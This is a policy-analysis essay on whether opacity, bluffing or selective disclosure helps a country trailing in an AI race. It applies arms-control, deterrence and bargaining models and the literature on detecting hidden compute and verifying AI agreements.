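# Does Secrecy Help the Country That Is Behind in an AI Race?

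## What a trailing state hides and why it might matter

Countries that compete in artificial intelligence (AI) can read each other's papers and try each other's products. They know much less about how many chips a rival owns, what its laboratories have built but not released, or how its armed forces use AI. The country that is behind can partly control what its rivals know by publishing, letting inspectors in, keeping quiet or exaggerating. Governments faced the same choice over warships, bombers and missiles long before AI.

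The choice is hardest when states are negotiating an agreement. A treaty that limits weapons, or AI, needs some way to check that both sides comply, and inspectors who can confirm that a weak country is not cheating will also learn that it is weak. Britain faced this problem in the early 1930s, when the great powers were discussing limits on armies and air forces. The Admiralty warned the cabinet that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was tolerable only while other countries did not know it. Britain resisted inspection, and the talks produced no limits on land or air forces. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) treats this as one case of a general problem that also troubled nuclear diplomacy from the Baruch Plan of 1946 onward. The weaker side has a reason to refuse inspection, but it is harder to say whether refusing leaves it better off.

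The *leader* is the country ahead in the race. The *trailing state* is the country whose most capable AI systems, or the means to build them, are behind those of its main rival. In 2026 the United States leads by most measures and China trails it, but the size of the gap is disputed. David Edelman, a technology official in the Obama White House, said it was three, six or 18 months, depending on whom one asks, in the Brookings podcast episode *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026).

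*Opacity* means that a rival cannot reliably tell what a state's capabilities are, whether because the state stays silent, denies access or is deliberately ambiguous. A *bluff* is an active claim to more strength than the state has, which, unlike silence, gives the rival something to disprove. *Selective disclosure* means showing some capabilities and hiding others.

Coe and Vaynman model the inspection problem as a bargaining game between a state that might arm and a rival that watches it. The arming state can stay closed, leaving the rival with only its own spies and satellites, or open up, making the rival more likely to catch any secret arming. For a deal to hold, the chance *p* that the rival catches secret arming in any period must reach some floor *L*, or the arming state gains by cheating. But whatever raises *p* may also show the rival where to strike or how to win an arms race.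 Above some ceiling *H*, the rival does better to break the deal and use what it has learned. A deal with inspections can therefore exist only if *L* is no greater than *H*. This is always possible if inspections reveal nothing useful in a fight, however great the temptation to cheat, but if they reveal a lot, any inspections thorough enough to deter cheating would also give the rival reason to break the deal.

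So refusal can be rational, though its consequences may be unpleasant. Without a deal, the arming state in this model keeps its secrets and arms, and its rival tolerates that, arms in turn or attacks. The model also leaves out an important case, in which a state hopes its rival will overestimate its strength or hesitate out of doubt. In the model, both players know each other's strength from the start, and the only secret is whether one of them is arming.

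### What a state can hide in AI

*Compute*, the chips and data centers on which developers train and run AI systems, is the most visible part of AI development. A site with about 10,000 H100-equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of comparison) draws some 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks odd on a building of its size. Smaller sites are harder to spot. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the cooling at a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket, and a site with 100 fits in a 12-meter container with nothing distinctive outside. The paper cites a satellite-image classifier that found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but none of the smaller ones.

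They conclude that outsiders can mostly find sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them. They cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. They acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on a single open analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

A state could also try to hide a training run by distributing it across many small "islands" of chips, which each train a copy of the same model and occasionally exchange updates. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that even a 16-chip island draws about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 American households. Analysts with the right power data could pick it out unless it sat behind the meter of a larger customer. Larger islands are harder to hide. A single site able to finish a training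 run of 10^27 operations in two years would need roughly 20,000 H100s, and only about fifty industrial sites in the United States draw enough power to mask it. Power monitoring is much less useful to a foreign rival than to an inspector who can see the grid's records, because those records belong to the trailing state's own utilities.

*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study from the Federation of American Scientists, shows that an analyst can track a data center's construction, cooling and power equipment from orbit but cannot directly observe the processors inside. Its two case studies, in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee, found mismatches between what companies had announced and what was on the ground. A state therefore cannot easily claim a giant data center that it has not built, but it might claim that a half-empty one is full of chips.

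The larger doubt is about the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that the computing power smuggled into China through 2025 was between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The range is wide largely because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected; the estimate allows for anything from 10% to 80%. The gap between the low and high figures is more than ten times the largest hidden site that Koopmanschap and Barten worry about. Finding a data center also does not establish what it is for. Epoch AI, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, concedes that even a perfect analysis of a site may not show who uses it or how much.

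Training methods are easier to conceal than any of this. Chips and data centers are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out, and research needs relatively few chips. A better training method exists as code and in the heads of a few dozen people, so a rival needs an informant or a break-in to learn of it. Good methods also make compute a less reliable guide to capability. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, raises this as a difficulty for treaties, since a training run within a compute limit might still produce the system the limit was meant to prevent. A rival can likewise count a state's chips correctly and still misjudge its capabilities.

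Outsiders' knowledge of finished models depends almost entirely on what the developer chooses to release. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and test. Edelman compared a closed model to eating at a restaurant and an open one to getting the recipe. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba release open-weight models, and American engineers can examine them for as long as they like. These examinations show only the minimum the developer can do, because it may also have an *internal model*, one it has built and uses but has not released.

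It is normal for a developer to have a model it hasn't released. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) reports that frontier companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, and that the American company Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. A government that wanted to extend that period to a year would mainly have to worry about leaks and spies.

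Military uses of AI are hard to distinguish from civilian ones. Daley observes that a single cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs, and that it looks the same in a satellite image in every case. This overlap also makes inspection risky for the state that allows it. To confirm that a training run stayed under some limit, an inspector may ask for chip inventories, network traffic and details of the workload. The same information could reveal which sites support national-security work and how fast the state can mobilize its compute. In Coe and Vaynman's framework, AI raises the minimum inspection needed to verify compliance and lowers the maximum a state can safely accept.

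Intentions are the hardest to see, and a government that wants to reveal them may have no convincing way to do so. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, describes Chinese policymakers as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning they want AI throughout the economy and care much less about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system capable of basically any cognitive task humans can do. Edelman, in the same conversation, agreed that Beijing is after applications but thought the idea of a race was more deeply embedded in politics there than in the United States. Both may be right, and an American official who must plan for the more worrying interpretation cannot settle the question with anything that can be counted.

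### What secrecy can change

A trailing state that has found a better training method has good reason to keep it secret, whatever it thinks about deterrence, because rivals may try to steal it. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions of a tabletop exercise in which players act as governments and AI companies. Theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events in the exercise.

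Apart from protecting against theft, secrecy helps a trailing state only through its effect on the leader's behavior. *Conceal or Reveal?*, by Green and Long, describes the trade-off for secret military capabilities in peacetime. A state that reveals a capability may gain politically, but its adversary can start on countermeasures. A state that conceals one keeps it useful for war but wins no concessions with it, because adversaries remain, in the abstract's words, "unaware of, and unimpressed by, the real balance of power". A trailing state usually has weakness to hide instead, and it hopes the leader will overestimate its strength, but the leader may then act on that overestimate.

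That action could help the trailing state in two ways:

- *Deterrence by uncertainty*: the leader holds back from an attack because it cannot be sure what it would face or whether it would destroy everything that matters.
- *Bargaining leverage*: the trailing state gets better terms because the leader believes that refusing them would cost it more.

It could also do harm in three:

- *Worst-case assessment*: the leader's analysts fill the gaps in their evidence with the most threatening plausible assumption.
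- *Faster racing*: the leader spends more and takes less care in order to stay ahead of a rival that may be closer than it looks.
- *Preventive attack*: the leader turns to military action or sabotage to stop its rival from becoming stronger later, without waiting for an imminent attack.

These are possibilities, and some of them exclude each other. For example, doubt about what the trailing state has could deter a leader from attacking or prompt a preventive attack, but not both at once.

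### Compared with what, and for whom

Secrecy should be compared with the best alternative the trailing state could actually get, which will often be selective disclosure or limited inspection. Secrecy looks good next to full openness, which would give the leading state a list of targets and weaknesses, but hardly any state has to choose between those two.

Governments have long practiced selective disclosure. In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken studies how a government decides what to reveal, what to conceal and for how long. His cases include American bombers and stealth aircraft. Whether or not anyone planned it, a country is already doing something similar if its companies publish open-weight models while keeping better ones private.

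Limited inspection has at least one good precedent. In the early 1980s, during talks on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", but eventually decided that it could not accept its own proposal. Later in the decade, its negotiators asked for access to a single missile production facility and devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. Everyone understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. According to Coe and Vaynman, this narrower scheme and a change of mind in Moscow made the treaty possible.

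An equivalent for AI has been partly designed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, from security features inside chips to whistleblower programs and interviews with staff, meant to confirm that a state follows the rules without exposing its models, data or code. The personnel-based layers could start fairly soon. The chip-based layers need a good deal of research before they could stop a determined state from getting around them, and Daley regards it as conjecture that any system could prove compliance without exposing secrets when the adversary is a state. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful, because physical access to data centers can often substitute for missing technology. They are right about that, but physical access is exactly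 what a weak state fears. The comparison should therefore include limited inspection but give it less weight.

Monitoring can run both ways, and Daley notes that a country that expects to fall behind may welcome advance warning of the other side's large training runs. A leader that expects its advantage to last has much less reason to give such warning. A trailing state that rules out all monitoring therefore protects its own secrets but gives up a chance to learn the leader's.

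The people who run a state may also keep secrets for their own benefit, even when secrecy harms the state. Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it went on obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman explain this by the fear that inspectors would help the United States overthrow Saddam Hussein. Iraq had reason to fear this, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and the office that concealed the weapons programs also handled Saddam's personal security. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003. In the Soviet Union, the political leadership had concluded by the mid-1980s that its generals opposed inspections more to cover up waste and incompetence than to protect military power.

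Opacity might spare a trailing state an attack or win it a better deal, but still leave everyone else worse off by making AI less safe. Baker and colleagues note that states may be unwilling to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same. Two countries that cannot check each other may both cut corners on safety, which would also endanger the one that gained from hiding.

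## How doubt about hidden strength can deter an attack

A country with a few nuclear weapons can deter a much stronger one if the stronger one cannot be sure of destroying them all in a first strike. The weaker country does not have to prove that any of its weapons would survive.

Strategists call this doubt first-strike uncertainty. Wu (2013), in *Certainty of Uncertainty*, a study of China's nuclear force, defines it as the probability that a state which strikes first will suffer nuclear retaliation. The probability needed to deter an attack depends on the stakes. Let *q* be the chance of retaliation, *L* the loss it would cause and *G* what the attacker hopes to gain. An attacker who weighs only expected gain and loss will strike only if *G* is greater than *qL*. A chance of retaliation just above 1% is therefore enough to deter if *L* is a hundred times *G*, but the chance must exceed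 50% if *L* is only twice *G*.

Nuclear weapons make *L* enormous. Denis Healey, a British defense secretary whom Wu quotes, thought American retaliation needed only 5% credibility to deter the Russians, but 95% to reassure the Europeans.

### Finding every weapon

Suppose a state has *n* weapons and an attacker has a chance *p* of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is *p^n*. If *p* is 0.9, the attacker has a 35% chance of complete success against 10 weapons and a 12% chance against 20. To be 90% confident of destroying all 20, it would need a *p* of about 0.995. With *p* at 0.9, two of the 20 would survive on average, and if they were nuclear, each could destroy a city.

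Hiding where the weapons are lowers *p*. Mobile launchers can be very hard to hit. Wu cites the 1991 Gulf War, when the American-led coalition made 1,460 strikes against Iraq's Scud missiles, with no evidence that it destroyed a single mobile launcher. Wu adds that the United States watches China's missiles much more closely than it watched Iraq's. Hiding how many weapons there are creates doubt that better aim cannot remove. If the attacker thinks there is a 20% chance that it doesn't know about every weapon, then even if it is certain to destroy all the ones it knows about, its chance of complete success is at most 80%.

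The arithmetic overstates the defender's odds, though, because it assumes that each weapon's survival is independent of the others'. If one informant can list every garrison, the missiles may all survive or all be lost together, and the attacker's chance of complete success could be close to 90% whether there are ten missiles or a hundred. According to Wu, weaker states tend to keep their mobile missiles in garrisons in peacetime. Chinese crews could also launch only from sites they had surveyed in advance, so in theory an attacker could prevent a launch by destroying those sites, without having to find the missiles.

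A surviving weapon also has to work. If half the surviving weapons would fail to launch or reach their targets, the chance that none of the 20 reaches its target rises from 12% to 36%.

Some attackers might settle for less than complete success. A government that thought nuclear war was coming anyway would rather destroy most of its enemy's weapons than none. American strategists call this damage limitation, and Glaser and Fetter (2016) examine whether the United States should keep the ability to do it against China. Doubt about hidden strength therefore protects best against an attacker that would otherwise stay at peace.

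### When doubt can take the place of weapons

*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) examines whether a state with no weapons could protect itself in the same way. Its model has a big power, which everyone knows is armed, and a small power that starts without advanced weapons. The small power first decides whether to pay for a weapons program, which succeeds with probability *σ*. It then decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes. Finally, the big power decides whether to attack.

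The small power does not know how much the big power wants a war. The big power could be a dove, which never attacks, a hawk, which attacks even an armed opponent, or an opportunist, which attacks an opponent it knows is unarmed but not an armed one. The big power, in turn, does not know whether the small power is "crazy" and might, for example, share its weapons with terrorists, though the chance of this is small. Inspectors can establish whether the small power has weapons but not whether it is crazy.

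If the small power's capabilities always come to light, it always tries to arm, because otherwise the opportunists will attack it. If it never admits inspectors, being unarmed is less dangerous, and it has less reason to pay for weapons. Let *k* be the cost of the program and *γ* the benefit of having the weapons if war comes. A normal (that is, not crazy) small power is indifferent about arming when

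*σγ* × (chance of attack) = *k*.

In the equilibrium with full ambiguity, the country arms just often enough to keep the chance of attack at that level. If it armed less often, more opportunists would risk an attack, and arming would be worthwhile again.

A made-up example that fits the model's assumptions shows what the small power gains and loses. Half the possible big-power leaders are doves, a quarter are opportunists and a quarter are hawks. The program works 80% of the time and costs 2.56. If attacked, the small power loses 10 if it is unarmed and 2 if it is armed. The cost of inspections is small enough to ignore.

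| | Full disclosure | Full ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| How often a normal small power tries to arm | Always | About half the time |
| Chance of attack if it is armed | 25% | 40% |
| Chance of attack if it is unarmed | 50% | 40% |
| Its total expected cost | 3.96 | 4.00 |

The "half the time" figure also depends on the big power's costs. Doubt makes the small power safer when it is unarmed and less safe when it is armed. The small power also saves money on weapons, and here the saving almost exactly cancels the extra danger. With other numbers, the small power could end up much better or much worse off.

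Secrecy does not always help the weaker side. Baliga and Sjöström find cases in which ambiguity helps the big power, because it faces fewer weapons, and hurts the small one, because some opportunists attack an armed state they would have left alone if they had known it was armed. The small power does better when there are many half-hearted opportunists, who would attack a state they knew to be unarmed but hold back when they are unsure.

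Whether the big power gains from ambiguity also depends on the cost of weapons. If they are very expensive, the small power would not arm even without ambiguity, so the big power gains nothing from it. If they are very cheap, the small power will probably arm anyway. At prices in between, ambiguity can replace enough of the small power's weapons to leave every type of big power better off.

The result depends on some strong assumptions. An armed state in this model keeps quiet because, if it showed its weapons, the big power would suspect it was crazy and attack. Without that fear, armed states would reveal their weapons, and the big power could infer that a silent state was unarmed. The small power must also arm some of the time, since secrecy deters nobody if everyone knows there are no weapons to hide. The model leaves out prestige and other peacetime benefits of having weapons. It also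 lets the big power decide only whether to attack, so the big power cannot respond to doubt by building more weapons.

### China's small, hidden force

American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before China tested its first nuclear device in October 1964. The following May, China dropped a bomb from an aircraft. For decades afterward it kept a small force and worked hard to hide it. Wu describes missiles in tunnels, camouflaged silos and launcher crews who stopped and took cover when warned of a satellite overhead. The United States and the Soviet Union gave each other the coordinates of their silos under arms-control treaties, and had enough weapons to do so safely. China believed that doing the same would weaken its deterrent.

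The political scientist Avery Goldstein has argued that a force like this can deter because no attacker could be sure of destroying all of it, but Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2006 that the United States could destroy it. Wu thinks that Lieber and Press assume perfect intelligence and that Goldstein too readily accepts that any doubt is enough to deter. Wu tries to work out how much doubt was enough from the dates when foreign governments began to believe that China could retaliate.

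In March 1969, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed river island. Over the following months, Moscow hinted at nuclear strikes and asked other governments how they would react to an attack on China's nuclear facilities. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson, 2010) cites a CIA estimate that China had fewer than ten DF-2 missiles and a handful of bombers. If a Soviet strike had an independent 90% chance of destroying each of ten weapons, there would be a 65% chance that at least one survived. Yet a former Soviet intelligence officer recalled that Moscow did not fear China's nuclear potential. Crews had to launch a DF-2 within hours of fueling it, the missile could reach only a few cities in the Soviet Far East, and the bombers were slow and easy to shoot down.

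China's leaders had no more faith in their nuclear force than the Soviets did. Mao told a visitor in 1968 that China was still, in a sense, a non-nuclear power. In October 1969, most of the leadership left Beijing because they feared a surprise attack.

China instead threatened "people's war", a long conventional and guerrilla war against hundreds of millions of people. Gerson concludes that this was China's main deterrent. The Soviet defector Arkady Shevchenko recalled Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov saying in 1970 that a limited strike would lead to endless guerrilla warfare and that a large nuclear strike would lead to world war. If the threat of people's war held Moscow back, China's most useful strength in 1969 was visible to everyone. China had also agreed to the border talks that Moscow wanted, so the Soviet leaders may have held off partly because their threats had worked.

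Foreign opinion changed in the mid-1970s, once China had deployed about 25 DF-3s, a mobile missile with a longer range. The DF-3 was poorly suited to surviving an attack because it needed a convoy of service trucks and its crews at first took at least four hours to prepare a launch. American intelligence nevertheless concluded in 1974 that China had "a modest but credible nuclear retaliatory capability against the USSR", thanks partly to concealment and mobility.

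Few of China's missile regiments could launch anything without outside technicians, and by Wu's reading China's leaders did not trust their ability to retaliate until about 1984. For ten years, then, China's rivals had more confidence in its deterrent than its own leaders did. Wu attributes this to worst-case assessment. Foreign analysts could find evidence that missiles were in place but could not easily tell whether the crews could fire them, so they assumed the crews could.

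This is the best evidence from China that opacity can make a weak state look stronger than it is, but it is much weaker evidence that opacity prevented an attack. Wu dates when foreign governments came to believe China could retaliate, but does not identify a leader who later wanted to strike and decided against it because some Chinese missiles might survive. Wu has no internal Soviet estimates and relies on a Russian expert writing in 1994. Wu also has no foreign estimates for the years after the mid-1970s and assumes that the doubt persisted.

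A later simulation, in Wu's *Living with Uncertainty*, makes the same problem sharper. Wu modeled nuclear exchanges and found Chinese retaliation "far from assured" against the Soviet Union in 1984 and against the United States in 2000 and 2010. Wu infers that China needs very little to feel it has an effective deterrent. The result could also mean that nobody was seriously considering an attack. Other restraints were certainly at work, including the risk of a wider war and the taboo against using nuclear weapons. China's own approach gives weight to that taboo, according to *Merits of Uncertainty*, the Belfer Center's summary of a seminar Wu gave.

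Lieber and Press have since made a broader case against relying on small forces. *Just Like Yesterday* (2023), a review of recent books on nuclear strategy, summarizes their view that states struggle to reach and keep a nuclear stalemate. China has been enlarging its arsenal, which suggests that its leaders want to depend less on doubt about its strength.

Israel is a weaker test of whether doubt deters an attack. It has never declared a nuclear arsenal, and Baliga and Sjöström cite the explanation that silence gives it a deterrent without the sanctions or regional arms race that a declaration might bring. *Baliga and Sjostrom on strategic ambiguity and arms proliferation* (2008), a blog post about a seminar on their paper, calls Israel particularly puzzling because most people believe it has the weapons anyway. Israel's silence probably has more to do with diplomacy than with making an attacker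 unsure of its strength.

### What carries over to AI

AI may change how long doubt about hidden nuclear weapons lasts. If better analysis of satellite images raised the chance of finding and destroying each of 20 hidden weapons from 90% to 99%, the chance of destroying all of them would rise from 12% to 82%. But AI can also help the side that is hiding. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) model secret nuclear programs by subtracting a score for detection from a score for concealment. They start detection at 50 and concealment at 20, then let AI improve concealment along a smooth curve while detection improves in occasional jumps, usually after a crisis. The scores are assumptions, and they do not offer the model as a forecast. Their more persuasive point is that uncertainty about which side is ahead will grow, so a state that relies on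 concealment may not know when its concealment has stopped working.

The difficulty of finding every missile helps protect a small nuclear force, because an attacker that destroys nine of ten missiles may still lose a city to the tenth. The difficulty of finding every data center does little to protect an AI training program, because a model under development cannot retaliate. An attacker that destroys nine of ten equal-sized data centers leaves the trailing state with a tenth of its compute and achieves most of what it wanted.

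Secrecy does more to protect a finished model than to protect the training of a better one. The trained parameters are a file, and a government can keep copies in many places. An attacker would have to find every copy to get rid of the model, and might decide that the attempt was not worth making. The trailing state would still need chips to run the surviving copies, but Koopmanschap and Barten found that sites with a hundred or even a thousand advanced chips are easy to disguise, so it could probably keep some use of the model.

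Baliga and Sjöström's result also applies poorly to AI. In their model, doubt can replace weapons because a normal small power gets nothing from its weapons unless there is a war. AI is useful even in peacetime, for business, research and military planning. A trailing state will want to build as much of it as it can whether or not its rival is unsure of its strength, so the leader cannot expect the trailing state to build less in return for being allowed secrecy.

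A real leader can also build more, an option the model leaves out. The same doubt could therefore stop it from attacking and make it race harder. Wu describes something similar with nuclear weapons. Uncertainty helped China by allowing it to keep a small force, while American planners needed a larger one because they wanted to be able to deal with every uncertainty. Racing does not invite immediate retaliation as an attack does, so the threat of retaliation gives the leader little reason to slow down.

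AI secrecy probably adds little to China's protection against an open military attack, since its nuclear weapons already make one extremely dangerous. Secrecy could matter more against sabotage or hacking, which a leader might consider too minor to provoke a nuclear response. A hidden AI system that was good at breaking into computer networks might itself be a means of retaliation. A leader planning to sabotage a Chinese data center would have to consider whether China had an internal model that could shut down American power stations or banks. Gerson thought weaker adversaries of the United States might use cyber threats in this way, much as China used the threat of people's war in 1969.

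A cyberattack threat is hard to demonstrate without weakening it. China could test a bomb in 1964 without making its next bomb any less destructive, but a state that shows how it would break into a power grid gives the grid's operators a chance to fix the flaw. The leading country may not realize there is anything to fear if the state says nothing, and it cannot tell a hint from a bluff.

AI could ease this problem somewhat. A state whose models found new flaws quickly could reveal a few as evidence that it can find more, leaving the leader unsure how many others it already knew about. But this would also warn the leader to search its own networks, probably with better models. Most cyberattacks also do far less harm than a nuclear weapon and are easier to recover from, so *L* is smaller and *q* has to be larger. A leader might be deterred by a 5% chance of losing a city but accept a 5% chance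 of losing electricity for a week.

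## What secrecy is worth in negotiation

A small chance of losing a city can be enough to stop an attack. Uncertainty about the trailing state's strength has less effect in a negotiation, because the leading state bases its concessions on how strong the trailing state probably is. A small chance that it is very strong raises the offer only a little. The leading state also knows that weak states want to appear strong.

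James Fearon used this problem in 1995 to explain why wars happen, as Arlt (2018) recounts in *Arms Races and the Onset of War*. Both sides lose something by fighting, so if they can divide what they are fighting over, some division would leave both better off than war. They may fail to find it because each has reason to misrepresent its strength and neither can trust the other's claims.

### Arming out of sight

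A state that looks weaker than it is can show its strength by building weapons. Kydd (2000), in *Arms Races and Arms Control*, models two states in a dispute. One makes an offer, both spend part of their national income on weapons, and they bargain again before deciding whether to attack. If each knows what the other can afford, they can foresee how a race would end and settle on those terms at the start. They race when one of them doubts that the other can bear the cost. The state that seems too poor to compete turns down a bad offer and arms until its rival sees that it can afford to. War never follows in this model, because both sides see the weapons before the second round of talks and the doubt is resolved.

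Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) explain in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* why states might hide what they build. In their model, two states start with no secrets and invest in military capacity before they bargain. Each has reason to keep the other guessing about how much it has built, even though this uncertainty creates a risk of war.

Suppose a leader and a trailing state are dividing something worth 100, and the leader makes one final offer. Each side would lose 10 by going to war. An armed trailing state would win half the time, so it expects 40 from a war, while an unarmed one would win a fifth of the time and expects 10. The trailing state would have to spend 15 to arm.

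If the leader were sure the state had armed, it would offer 40, but then the state would do better to take the 40 without arming. If the leader were sure the state had not armed, it would offer 10, and the state could secretly arm, refuse the offer and fight for a net 25. The leader therefore can't be sure either way, and both sides randomize. The state arms 60% of the time, and the leader offers 40 half the time and 10 the other half. They fight when the leader offers 10 to an armed state, which happens 30% of the time.

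In this example, an unarmed state averages 25, but it would get only 10 if the leader could see that it was unarmed. The leader's doubt is therefore worth 15 to it, the same amount it saved by not arming. However, a state that armed openly would be offered 40 and, after spending 15 on arms, would also end up with 25, with no risk of war. Secret arming is tempting whenever the leader does not expect it, but once the leader does, the trailing state is no better off than if it had armed openly. The two payoffs are equal because the leader has the power to make a final offer.

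As with deterrence, the unarmed state gains only because the leader thinks it could have armed. If arming cost 50 and the leader knew this, the leader would offer 10 every time. Similarly, a trailing state that lacks the chips for a powerful AI system can benefit from secrecy only if the leader thinks it might have found the chips or a way to do without them.

### Strong states that pretend to be weak

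In the autumn of 1950, American commanders had to decide whether to advance through North Korea to the Chinese border. China had warned them not to, but had made few visible preparations for war. In late November the commanders estimated that at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced more than 440,000 United Nations troops. China had actually moved more than 300,000 soldiers into Korea. They had marched at night and hidden by day, and they defeated the UN offensive.

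In *Feigning Weakness*, Slantchev (2010) asks why China hid an army that might have deterred the advance if the Americans had seen it. The strategist Thomas Schelling had found the choice hard to explain, since it brought "stunning tactical advantages but no prospect of deterrence". Slantchev argues that showing the army would have made it less useful, because American aircraft could have bombed the troops before they reached the front and Washington could have sent a larger force.

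In the model, a state makes a demand and its rival either accepts it or fights. A rival that fights must also decide whether to buy extra forces, which we can suppose cost 10% of the value of the prize. They are worth buying against a strong state, whose chance of winning they would cut from 70% to 50%, but not against a weak one, whose chance they would cut only from 30% to 25%. The rival will buy them if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that the state is strong. A strong state that passes for weak therefore goes into any war with a 70% chance of winning instead of 50%.

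A strong state sometimes makes the modest demand that a weak one would make, so that it keeps the advantage of surprise if there is a war. If the rival accepts the demand, the strong state gets less than it could have by revealing its strength. If the rival refuses, the strong state can surprise it. A leader therefore cannot safely assume that a rival is weak because it has not shown its strength. But this kind of secrecy is most useful to a state that expects to fight, and by using it China lost its best chance of keeping American troops away from its border without a war.

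### When silence reveals weakness

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published an argument that suggests secrecy should not help weak states at all. They wrote about sellers who know more than buyers about the quality of their goods. If sellers can easily prove quality, the one with the best goods will do so. Buyers then expect worse goods from the sellers who stay silent, so the second-best seller also offers proof. This continues until only the seller with the worst goods is silent, and buyers can infer that its goods are the worst. Economists call this unraveling.

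Suppose the trailing state is equally likely to be strong, middling or weak. If the leader knew which kind it faced, it would concede 60 to a strong state, 20 to a middling one and 10 to a weak one. If it cannot tell, it concedes the average of these amounts across the kinds it expects to stay silent. The table shows what each kind of state ends up with after paying for any proof.

| | Proof costs 2 | Proof costs 20 | Proof costs 50 |
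|---|---|---|---|
| Strong state | 58 (proves it) | 40 (proves it) | 30 (silent) |
| Middling state | 18 (proves it) | 15 (silent) | 30 (silent) |
| Weak state | 10 (silent) | 15 (silent) | 30 (silent) |

The weak state stays silent in all three columns. It does better as the downsides of offering proof grow, because stronger states then stay silent too. Silence therefore protects a weak state only when strong states also have good reasons to be silent.

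A country may have to reveal where its forces are to prove that it has a large force, or give away a better training method to prove that it has one. Some claims are also impossible to check. For several years outsiders could not count Soviet missiles, so Nikita Khrushchev could press the West over Berlin by boasting of missiles that the Soviet Union mostly did not have.

The value of secrecy also depends on timing. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao 2018) models two firms racing through two stages of research, the first of which may prove impossible. A firm that solves the first stage can announce the solution and collect a reward, but its rival can then start on the second stage too. Firms announce early successes and hide later ones, hoping that a discouraged rival is about to give up. After a certain point, a silent firm may have failed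 or may be working on the second stage alone. This motive for secrecy fits AI poorly, since the United States is not about to quit, but a Chinese laboratory with a new training method still has to choose between credit now and a private head start.

The general ability of an AI system is unusually easy to prove. A developer can let outsiders test a model without giving them its parameters. It can also publish a computer-checked proof of a hard theorem, which anyone can verify without learning how the model found it. A Chinese company with a much better model than its rivals would have strong commercial reasons to do one or the other. Unraveling should therefore work fairly well, and long silence about general ability will probably look like weakness unless the government has ordered it. The leading country can infer much less from silence about military AI, hidden compute or the supply of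 domestic chips, because proving any of these would expose something worth protecting.

Green and Long argue that whether a state should reveal a secret military capability depends mainly on how easily an adversary who knew about it could counter it, and on whether the state has other ways of doing the same job. By that standard, a trailing state gains by showing that its models are good at science or engineering, because the leader cannot counter that ability just by knowing about it. A method of breaking into a particular network is worth hiding unless the state has many more like it. A training method is also worth hiding, because the leader can copy it and probably has more chips to use it on.

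Reich (2022), in *Signaling Strength with Handicaps*, argues that strong states can show their strength by deliberately making themselves less effective in combat, which sets them apart from weaker ones. Revealing a few software flaws as evidence of more would work similarly, because it also gives up something valuable. Releasing a good open-weight model is a weaker signal, because the developer may have something better in reserve or may only want customers.

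### Agreements and what they reveal

Secrecy can also prevent an agreement that the trailing state would have liked. Coe and Vaynman found that inspections have to deter cheating without showing the rival how to win a fight. Suppose a state would gain 30 from secret arming if nobody noticed and lose 20 if it were caught. The chance of being caught must then be at least 60% to deter cheating. If inspectors could reach 60% by checking one factory gate, a deal would be possible. If they had to tour every military base, the state might be right to refuse.

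In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI overlap too much for outsiders to tell them apart as they can with nuclear programs, whose infrastructure is observable and has few other uses. They call this an arms-control "dead zone". They propose that leading states and companies form a kind of cartel that would require military AI to be recognizably different from civilian AI, for instance by running on distinct hardware, so that inspectors could look at less. A trailing state would still have to give up the ambiguity that hides its military work, and it may value that ambiguity more than the agreement.

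A leader might be able to trade technology for restraint. *The IAEA Solution*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models a pact in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programs and helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully. The laggard might not believe a promise of money, because the leader could stop paying later. Sharing technology leaves the laggard able to resume the race if the leader breaks its word.

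When the rewards for coming first are high, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is neither too large nor too small. This is probably because the leader sees no need to make concessions to a laggard that is far behind, while a laggard that is close behind would rather try to win.

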